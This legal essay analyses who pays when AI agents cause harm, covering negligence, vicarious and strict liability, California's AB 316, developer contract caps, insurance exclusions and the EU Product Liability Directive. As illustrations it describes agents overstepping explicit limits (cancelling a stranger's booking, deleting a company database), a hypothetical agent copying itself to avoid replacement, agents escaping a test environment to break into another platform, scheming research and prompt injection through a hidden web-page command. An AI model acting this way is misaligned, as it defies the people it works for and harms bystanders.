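An AI agent can also harm people who never bought or sold anything through it. They have no contract to rely on, so they sue in tort, for wrongs such as negligence. A limit on the agent's authority protects the principal much less in a tort case than in a contract dispute.

Suppose a caterer tells its AI agent to find cold storage for Friday and forbids it to change other customers' bookings. The only cold store in town is full. The agent cancels a fishmonger's booking and takes the space, and $12,000 worth of the fishmonger's fish spoils. If a human assistant had done this, the caterer would probably have to pay, despite having forbidden it.

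### Why an employer pays for conduct it forbade

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. That test suits a seller who can ask questions before shipping goods, but the fishmonger had no belief about the agent and no chance to ask. Instructions would also be too easy a defence in tort, because any employer could tell its drivers never to cause an accident and then disclaim liability for every accident.

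In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but one of them pulled across the road to block a rival and damaged the rival's bus. The company was still liable because the driver was competing for passengers, which was his job, even if he did it in a way his employer had prohibited.

Section 7.07 of the Restatement of Agency contains the modern American rule. An employer is vicariously liable (liable without any fault of its own) for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An employee acts within that scope when performing assigned work or "engaging in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An assistant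 who cancels the fishmonger's booking to make room for the caterer's food is clearly within the scope.

Employers are not liable when employees go off on business of their own, which an English judge in *Joel v Morison* (1834) called "a frolic". A van driver is usually still at work during a short detour for lunch, but usually not when taking the van to another town to visit a friend.

Some courts care less about the employee's purpose. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened the valves of the dry dock holding it, damaging the dock. Although this served nobody's purpose, the Second Circuit held the government liable because it was foreseeable that sailors going to and from the ship might damage the dock. California courts similarly ask whether the act was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss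 as a cost of the employer's business.

### Whether software can go off on business of its own

The purpose test is hard to apply to an AI agent. If software intends nothing, it never intends to serve its deployer, so a literal reading of section 7.07 could put any independent course of conduct by the agent outside the scope of employment. The deployer would then face less liability as the software became less predictable.

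It makes more sense to look at the task the agent was doing. The caterer's agent cancelled the booking because it had to find storage, and the caterer got the space. The situation is similar to *Limpus*. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also trying to fix a problem in its assigned work. If the deletion had destroyed a stranger's data as well, a court using this approach would treat the deletion as part of the job.

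A frolic is easier to imagine if the agent does something unrelated to any task. Gabison and Xian discuss research on "scheming", in which a model pursues aims that conflict with its principal's while appearing to comply. Suppose the caterer's agent copied itself onto the fishmonger's computer to avoid being replaced, and crashed the fishmonger's system. Because this has nothing to do with cold storage, the caterer would have a decent argument under the purpose test that it should not pay. Under the foreseeability test, that argument gets weaker with every published incident of this kind.

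Courts should be slow to accept a frolic defence for software. If a van driver causes harm while on a frolic, the victim can still sue the driver, but an AI agent can't be sued, so its victim would have to prove that a person or company was at fault, or bear the loss.

Liability is less clear when an outsider manipulates the agent into harming a stranger. An employee who takes a bribe to harm a stranger is working for whoever paid it, but one who is tricked while trying to do the job is usually still within the scope of employment. An AI agent that obeys a command hidden in a web page looks more like the tricked employee. The stranger may do better to sue the deployer in negligence, arguing that it should have guarded against a known trick.

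### Torts that an agent's apparent authority makes possible

Section 7.08 of the Restatement makes a principal vicariously liable for some torts outside the scope of employment, whatever the agent's motive. The agent must commit the tort while dealing or communicating with a third party on the principal's behalf, or claiming to, and actions taken with apparent authority must either constitute the tort or enable the agent to conceal it.

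The US Supreme Court applied the same idea in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society published safety codes for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of Hydrolevel's competitor, arranged for the society to send a letter implying that Hydrolevel's safety device broke the code. The competitor showed the letter to customers, and Hydrolevel lost sales. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law, even though it had not approved the letter or gained from it, because people believed the letter when they saw the society's name on it.

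Hydrolevel itself had not relied on the letter. A business could be in the same position if a rival's AI sales agent emailed customers from an official address and falsely told them that the business was under investigation. The rival could not avoid liability merely by proving that it had told the software to discuss only prices.

The rule doesn't help the fishmonger. The agent took the storage space by changing a booking, and nothing suggests that anyone allowed the change because of the caterer's name. When an agent misinforms its deployer's own customers, as Air Canada's chatbot did, there is a separate question of whether the customers reasonably relied on what it said.

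### Three bases for the fishmonger's claim

Sections 7.07 and 7.08 cover human agents and companies. A court that regards the AI agent as a tool could extend them by analogy, rely on ordinary negligence, or hold the deployer strictly liable even if it was careful. The choice matters most when the caterer was careful. The table omits claims against the cold store or the developer.

| Who bears the $12,000 | The caterer ignored an earlier wrongful cancellation | The caterer was careful, but the agent broke its rule | The booking looked expired, and a careful assistant would also have cancelled it |
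|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Caterer | Fishmonger | Fishmonger |
| Vicarious liability by analogy | Caterer | Caterer | Fishmonger |
| Strict liability | Caterer | Caterer | Caterer |

### Vicarious liability by analogy

Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares AI with several things the law already covers, such as products and animals, and argues for treating it as an agent whose human principal is liable for the harm it does. Her approach doesn't require the software to be a legal person or the victim to prove that the principal was at fault.

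The best objection to holding the deployer vicariously liable is that software owes nobody a legal duty and so cannot commit a tort. An employer's vicarious liability depends on a tort by the employee, so a court would first have to treat the software's conduct as a tort before holding the deployer liable for it.

One approach is for courts to ask whether the same conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it. This avoids pretending that the software owed a duty, and it stops a business from reducing its liability to strangers by replacing staff with software. But the test works only where there is a comparable human job. It is easy to judge an assistant who cancels a stranger's booking, but nobody employs a person to compare 50,000 suppliers in a minute, so it is less clear what a careful person would have done in that role.

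The deployer can also argue that the AI agent is more like an independent contractor. Gabison and Xian note that hiring a contractor does not make the principal vicariously liable, and that courts look at the contract and at how much control the principal exercised. A caterer that rents its agent by the month and can't change the underlying model might say that it controls the result but not the method, as it would with a plumber. This argument is weaker if the caterer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and can stop it halfway through a task. It is also weaker because a plumber has their own business and usually insurance, so someone harmed by the plumber's work can sue the plumber instead of the customer.

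### Wrongs that require an intention

Some torts and most crimes require a particular state of mind. The fishmonger might sue for intentional interference with its storage contract, for example, but nobody at the caterer intended to interfere, and the software arguably had no intentions.

The same problem affects hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only to a person who acts intentionally, and the Ninth Circuit did not count Perplexity's shopping assistant as a person. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to AI agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a similar warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that current law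 might make no one liable when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. That is true of offences requiring intent, but it overstates the gap in civil law, where the victim can often sue for negligence.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a more general solution, which is to judge AI by objective standards. A court could treat an AI agent as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care. Liability would fall on the people and companies that design and use the software. They argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

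Cancelling a booking at a full cold store obviously leaves the other customer without storage. Under the first version of the test, the court would therefore treat the agent as having intended to interfere with the fishmonger's contract, regardless of what happened inside the software.

But intention requirements often exist for a reason. In American defamation law, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because fear of liability for honest mistakes would discourage people from speaking. Attributing a fictional intention to software could remove that protection from the person who used it. Convicting a deployer of a crime on this basis would also be harsh.

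Despite this objection, the proposal can work if courts use it only to award compensation and consider why each tort requires intention. In the fishmonger's claim, the intention requirement mainly protects ordinary competition, such as outbidding someone for space. Cancelling a rival's booking without permission isn't ordinary competition, so applying an objective test would do little to weaken that protection.

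### Negligence in choosing, limiting and supervising the agent

Negligence is the easiest basis for a court to accept because it concerns the deployer's own conduct. It applies whether the software is an agent or a tool. The fishmonger must show that the caterer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss.

The caterer may have been careless in choosing the software, for instance by using an agent designed for drafting emails to manage bookings. Gabison and Xian compare this to negligent hiring, and poor monitoring to negligent supervision. They think a claim is more likely to resemble negligent supervision when one AI agent picks other agents to do parts of the task, because the deployer never selected those agents. The best evidence of carelessness is often the access the deployer gave the agent. A rule against changing other customers'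 bookings is a weak precaution if the deployer could have blocked such changes.

How much care is reasonable depends partly on cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the caterer's agent has a 2% chance each year of wrongly cancelling a booking and spoiling $12,000 worth of goods. The expected loss is $240 a year. If having a person approve every cancellation would cost $150 a year and prevent the problem, the caterer is negligent for not doing it. If the cheapest effective precaution costs $1,000 a year, the caterer can reasonably go without it, and the fishmonger bears any loss. Juries seldom have such precise numbers, but the comparison shows why negligence law leaves some losses with the victim.

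*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the law requires foresight of the kind of harm, not of the precise way it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This answers deployers' frequent defence that they could not have predicted what the software would do. The caterer didn't need to foresee this cancellation, only that an agent with access to a booking system might damage other people's bookings. Monroy adds in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards.

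Foreseeability can be read too broadly. If the fact that AI agents sometimes misbehave made every accident foreseeable, the requirement would exclude nothing. Foreseeability is also only part of the test for liability. A careful driver, for example, is not liable for every crash, even though everyone knows that cars crash.

The more serious objection to negligence is that careful deployers may still cause a lot of harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence is also hard to prove. A court can sometimes infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without it, but tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI agents overstep fairly often even when they have a safe alternative. An agent's misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that its deployer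 was careless, and the deployer holds the logs that would be better evidence.

What counts as reasonable care changes over time. As tools for limiting agents get cheaper, omitting them becomes harder to justify, and a deployer with incomplete logs may struggle to persuade a jury that it was supervising the agent.

In negligence cases, US courts also generally don't let a stranger recover purely financial losses. This rule doesn't affect the fishmonger, because the spoiled fish are damaged property. But a traveller who lost a rental booking when PocketOS's database disappeared, and had to pay more for a car elsewhere, would probably have had no negligence claim against the company, however careless it had been.

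### Strict liability

Strict liability would cover harm that an agent causes even though its deployer took reasonable care. US law already imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's third restatement of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it is not in common usage. Using an agent to book cold storage meets neither condition. A developer testing a system that could attack hospitals' computers would find it harder to avoid strict liability, though a court would still have to find a risk of physical harm.

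A legislature could go further and make every deployer strictly liable. The caterer would then pay the $12,000 even if no precaution had been worth its cost. It would still spend the $150 on checking cancellations, because that is less than the $240 in expected damages. It would also have a reason to consider whether to use the agent at all. If the agent saves the caterer only $100 a year and the remaining risk costs others $240, society is better off without it, but a caterer liable only for negligence would keep using it.

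*Law at the Speed of AI* objects that deployers could not manage the exposure. Without a practical way to trace responsibility and insure against losses, the scale of the risk would discourage people from using AI agents. The paper proposes its own registration and control system as the solution, which is a reason for caution about how severe it says the problem is, but insurers do need some record of past losses before they can set a price.

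Someone still has to bear the losses, though. A risk too uncertain for the caterer to insure is no easier to insure for the fishmonger, who doesn't know that the agent exists. The caterer also earns the profit. A stronger objection is that general strict liability would fall on low-risk uses as well as dangerous ones, and on small deployers who can do little about a defect in the model. Gabison and Xian report that many scholars would put strict liability on suppliers for that reason. Liability for defective products is a separate subject, but it suggests that a rule covering only deployers could leave out the party best able to prevent the harm.

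### The English legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest account so far of how ordinary private law applies to these harms. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, published this legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, and it does not bind courts.

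The statement concludes that English law can resolve most disputes over AI harms without special legislation. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the statement also considers developers of general-purpose models not usually liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A fishmonger in England would therefore try to hold the caterer liable before the company that trained the model.

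According to Pinsent Masons, the draft that preceded it assumed that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot be liable. This makes it difficult to hold the caterer vicariously liable for the software, because the doctrine requires a wrongdoer. The caterer could still be vicariously liable for a human employee who used the agent carelessly, and directly liable for its own negligence. If neither the caterer nor its staff did anything wrong, the fishmonger may well have no claim against it.

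### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, rules out only one defence. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final Senate vote, found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence and described only one attempt, by Air Canada. The bill was therefore a precaution, which the analysis presented as a way to keep existing negligence law working for AI.

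The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, which can matter to causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and show the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

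In the cold storage case, the caterer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that:

- the fish had gone bad before the agent cancelled the booking (causation)
- nobody could have expected an agent with its access to affect other customers (foreseeability)
- the cold store was partly at fault for letting one customer cancel another's booking (comparative fault)

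Suppose a jury finds the caterer 60% at fault and the cold store 40%. California generally makes each liable for all of a victim's economic loss, so the fishmonger could collect the full $12,000 from the caterer. The caterer could then seek $4,800 from the cold store. The jury presumably could not assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, because it is neither a person nor an entity that can pay.

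The barred defence is hard to distinguish from evidence on foreseeability. A defendant cannot argue "the agent did it, not us", but can argue "we tested the agent for a year, it never touched another booking, and we had no reason to expect this". Both arguments depend on the agent having acted unexpectedly, so a judge will have to decide which one the defendant is making.

Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law creates no new claim and does not make deployers strictly liable, so a fishmonger who cannot prove negligence or persuade a court to accept vicarious liability still loses. It also does not divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer.

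AB 316 is not limited to tort, and it is also unclear how far it applies to contract disputes. A seller suing over the $40,000 order might argue that the company is blaming its AI. The company would reply that it never agreed to the contract, which is different from denying responsibility for harm because the software acted autonomously. The company's reading seems better, because the law leaves other defences alone. No court appears to have ruled on this.

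### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so there was no customer to share the blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged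 more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He called the company's work since the incident "extensive and transparent", including published technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

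The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If AB 316 applies to a suit by the state, OpenAI can't rely on its agents' autonomy as a defence, but it can still dispute foreseeability. Earlier incidents would be strong evidence against OpenAI, provided California can prove that the company knew about them in time. Pusateri's point about other labs could help either side, because it suggests both that OpenAI was no less careful than its competitors and that the risk was well known.

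The case is unlikely to settle who compensates the victim of an AI agent. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court found that each defendant had committed 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, although the court could count violations differently. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to bring its own claim for damages, and a finding that OpenAI had misled its users would not prove that OpenAI had been negligent towards someone who never dealt with it.

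### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, also rejects the idea that responsibility ends when an agent goes "rogue". At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", as Brinsa reports. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

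That last point doesn't fit every case. The agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules, according to the company's founder. Ferguson's argument is more convincing if it covers access as well as instructions, because someone at a company decided what the agent could access.

In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed holding an AI company responsible for what its product could do, dissenting from the case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought the supplier of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. That view is compatible with his other position because Rytr's customers would have chosen to post the fake reviews, whereas a deployer whose agent harms a stranger can't point to another person who made the decision.

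Ferguson wants the FTC to use its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, and Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. But Ferguson's remarks are not law, and private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the fishmonger would still need a claim in tort.

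## When the developer pays, and how losses are passed on

A company that has to pay $12,000 because its AI agent ignored a spending limit can try to recover the money from the developer, which may have been able to prevent the mistake. There is no employee to sue for disobeying instructions. The company could claim for breach of contract, misrepresentation, negligence or a defective product, but under the developer's standard terms it will usually recover little or nothing.

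### What developers' terms provide

Leading developers make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give its agents and "are responsible for actions they take". Customers must also set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and promptly raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider. Google Cloud makes customers "solely responsible" for the tasks its AI agents perform. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all the software's actions and require them to acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended".

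These clauses probably don't excuse a developer that breaks a specific promise elsewhere in the contract. Limits on damages are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement cap damages at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Caps for trial versions are often lower, as in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*.

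The table is based on a hypothetical customer who has paid $200 a month for a year and proved a $12,000 claim limited only by the cap.

| Terms | Most the developer owes | Customer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the previous 12 months | $2,400 |
| OpenAI, business | Payments in the 12 months before the event, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $2,400, or $12,000 if an exception applies |
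| Anthropic, business trial versions | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower | $1,000 |
| OpenAI, business trial versions | Nothing | $0 |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is higher | $1,200 |

The consumer figure overstates what a consumer is likely to recover, because the same terms also exclude liability for direct damages as far as the law allows. Google Cloud limits its liability for preview products to $25,000 or the cap in the customer's main agreement, whichever is lower.

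### Breach of contract

The company first has to show that the developer broke a promise. Under its business agreement, OpenAI guarantees that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation describes a limit on order size, and a $40,000 order goes through despite exceeding it, the company has a good claim. If the documentation says only that the software tries to follow instructions, the developer may well have kept its promise. Anthropic supplies its business services "as is" and disclaims implied warranties, so a customer would probably need to have negotiated a separate promise.

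The contract must also allow recovery for this kind of loss. Both companies' business terms exclude indirect and consequential damages, although OpenAI's have some exceptions. A developer would call the $12,000 consequential, because the company lost it in a separate deal with a seller. The company could reply that it paid for software that would keep orders below $5,000, so the cost of a larger order follows directly from the breach. That reply is more convincing for a product sold to control purchasing than for a general-purpose model.

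If the company wins on both points, it recovers $2,400 and bears the other $9,600. If the loss is consequential, the company may get back only some of its fees. The cap in OpenAI's agreement applies to OpenAI's total liability, so three such orders in a year would cost the company $36,000, but the limit would still be $2,400. A new customer that had paid for only one month could recover at most $200.

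Many deployers buy an agent from a business that built it on another company's model. These deployers may have no contract with the model's developer, and the developer's liability cap limits what their supplier can recover. A small supplier that promises to cover its customers' losses in full could therefore have to pay for most of them itself.

Liability caps are not always enforceable. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with US businesses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. An unreliable agent alone would therefore not make the cap unenforceable.

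Some cap on the developer's liability is defensible, because a developer charging $200 a month doesn't know whether a customer will let the software order stationery or aircraft parts, and the customer decides how much the software may spend. This argument is weaker when the developer sells the spending limit as a safety feature. Businesses with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher liability cap for failures of that feature, even if they accept the standard cap for everything else.

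### Misrepresentation

If the developer's salesperson falsely said that the agent "cannot exceed your limit", and the company reasonably relied on that, the company may have a claim for misrepresentation. General praise such as "our most reliable agent" is usually too vague to support a claim. The developer can point to terms warning that the software makes mistakes, but a general warning is a weak defense against a specific assurance.

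A careless misstatement may still fall under the cap, but fraud is treated differently. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier falsely certified that its helicopter parts met the agreed specification. The Supreme Court of California allowed the buyer's fraud claim even though the faulty parts had injured nobody and the buyer's losses were financial. A developer could face a similar claim if it told customers that its agents could not exceed their limits when its own tests showed that they did. The customer would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or made it recklessly.

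### Negligence and defective products

Negligence and product liability claims rarely help a deployer that has lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, US courts generally limit buyers to contract claims for such losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered ships recover repair costs and lost income in tort when defective turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that commercial parties can negotiate who bears these losses.

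That reasoning applies less well to a small business that clicks through standard terms than to a shipping company. But without the rule, a developer could owe damages to anyone whose profits fell because of its software.

The rule would not apply if an AI agent switched off the company's refrigerators and spoiled its stock, because the company would have lost property. The company could then sue the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product. Some US courts are willing to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over alleged design defects in a chatbot app. But suing in tort doesn't necessarily avoid the cap. Anthropic's business terms expressly apply it to negligence and strict product liability.

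### When a third party can sue the developer

The fishmonger whose fish spoiled never agreed to the developer's liability cap, so it could claim the full $12,000 from the developer if it can prove that negligence or a defect caused the damage. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that contracts between businesses and suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators". The claim is stronger if the developer designed the agent to manage bookings and knew that it sometimes cancelled other people's, and weaker if the developer supplied a general model that the caterer connected to the booking system.

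The seller of the $40,000 order is in a worse position because it has lost only money and has no contract with the developer, so the economic loss rule will usually block a negligence claim. The seller might still sue if the developer itself made a false statement to it, such as certifying that the order was within the buyer's limit.

A developer that pays a third party may be able to pass the loss back to its customer. Under OpenAI's business agreement, a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's services must cover third-party claims related to that application. If the caterer had built its booking agent this way, OpenAI could ask it to reimburse the $12,000. The agreement's liability cap would not protect the caterer, because it does not apply to this obligation. Anthropic's consumer terms also require users to cover losses related to their use of the software's actions. Courts often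 read such clauses narrowly when the company seeking reimbursement was itself negligent, but a deployer may still have to reimburse the developer.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A developer may also be liable to outsiders as its customer's legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday. He received only rejections, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, as Chang describes in *Algorithm as Agent*.

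Federal laws against employment discrimination cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, but let him proceed with claims that its screening disproportionately harmed protected groups. On the facts alleged, Workday could be an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it, and its software recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way".

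The ruling is consistent with the view that software is a tool, because the alleged agent was Workday, a company that can consent and pay damages. It is harder to say whether employers control Workday, as principals must control their agents, when they can't inspect how its software makes decisions. Chang argues that they do, because they can reconfigure the software, audit its results, override its decisions and end the contract. Almost every business customer has some of these powers, so this test alone could make every supplier an agent. Chang would therefore also consider how much the software influences the decision, which would exclude a company that supplies only a database.

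*Mobley* depends on statutes that expressly make agents liable, so it doesn't extend to purchasing. If courts applied its reasoning there, a developer that ran a company's purchasing could be liable as the company's agent, much like the imaginary literary agency LitAI. The developer's liability cap would probably still limit the company's claim, but not a seller's claim for breach of warranty of authority.

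The case has continued without a decision on whether Workday's software discriminated:

- **May 2025:** Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday said its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.
- **January 2026:** Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional discrimination, a position two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive.
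- **March 2026:** The court did not accept that argument, and Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the effect of the 6 March order as "not much, carry on".

The plaintiffs then filed a third amended complaint. Duane Morris reports that the court granted parts of Workday's motion to dismiss it but denied most of the motion, mainly on procedural grounds.

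### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes some claims against developers easier. It applies to products that businesses put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

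The directive compensates individuals for:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless they use it for professional purposes

It does not compensate anyone for a bad bargain. The company with the $40,000 order has no claim, because it is not an individual and because its loss is purely financial. The shopper whose agent bought $600 headphones is an individual but has no claim either, because that loss is also purely financial. A fishmonger trading under their own name also could not claim for fish kept only for sale. But if a defective AI agent deletes someone's family photos, the developer could owe the cost of recovering them.

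For losses that qualify, the directive prevents a developer from using its contract to exclude or cap liability to the injured person. The developer can also be liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. These evidence rules matter for AI agents because the developer may hold the test results and records that explain what went wrong.

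### Insurance for AI agents

A deployer that can't recover from the developer may have insurance, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The definition of generative AI, quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers trained systems that can create "content or responses", which would include most AI agents built on language models.

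If the caterer's policy has the broadest exclusion, its insurer could refuse to cover the spoiled fish. The exclusion makes little difference to the $40,000 order, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a purchase the company regrets.

Some exclusions in other policies go further. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". An insurer could try to use that wording to deny a claim even if AI played only a minor part in the loss. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for several kinds of liability insurance, including errors and omissions policies, which typically cover mistakes in professional services.

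It is not yet clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects insurers to adopt them quickly but thinks some will charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies.

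An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover losses caused by it. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance could cover business interruption caused by AI, and Fenwick adds that technology errors and omissions policies could cover liability for software failures. But a cyber policy may be written with an intruder in mind. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid key, so an insurer could dispute whether that was a hack. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers reconsidering their policies because of AI agents.

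Some companies now offer dedicated cover. In November, the insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that covers AI agent incidents that fall outside standard cyber and general liability insurance (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The start-up Harbor has raised $10 million and plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and back the remaining risk with its own money (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

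A company buying such a policy should check whether it covers valid contracts the company didn't want, as well as accidents and lawsuits. If it does, the insurer might pay the $12,000 minus any deductible. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it would normally have only the rights the company had, so the 12-month cap would limit it to $2,400.

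## Proposals to change the rules

Most current proposals would make unwanted orders by AI agents easier to prevent or to prove, but only a few would change who pays. Under most of them, a company that pays $12,000 for an order it didn't want, and recovers at most $2,400 from the developer, would have no stronger claim than it has now.

### Whether the law needs to change

The argument for leaving the law unchanged is that it usually makes someone liable already. The deployer generally pays for an unwanted order if a court treats its software as a tool, and for harm to strangers if the deployer was careless. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw no need for special legislation in most disputes.

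Special rules would also create separate regimes for orders placed by AI agents and orders placed by people. If a statute released companies from any order that an AI agent placed above its limit, a company whose clerk placed the same order on an AI system's recommendation would still have to pay. Courts would then have to decide whether a person had really approved each disputed order, and companies would have a reason to remove people from purchasing.

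One argument for changing the rules is that when an AI agent replaces a clerk, the seller or the company loses a person it could have sued. Another is that AI agents are hard to predict. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, compares the incomplete specification of an agent's goals to an incomplete contract, and concludes that developers can't be sure what the agent is trying to achieve.

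An AI agent's speed can make its mistakes more expensive. A clerk who misreads a limit might place one bad order before a manager notices. An agent that places one every two minutes would place 30 in an hour, and at $12,000 each the losses would reach $360,000. If the sellers' software accepts the orders automatically, nobody on either side has a chance to question them.

The speed and unpredictability of AI agents are good reasons to check orders before they go out, but weaker reasons to change who pays for mistakes, because a company that already has to pay for its software's mistakes has a strong incentive to install such checks. The absence of a human clerk matters mainly where a court applies agency law and finds that the AI agent had no authority.

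### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply

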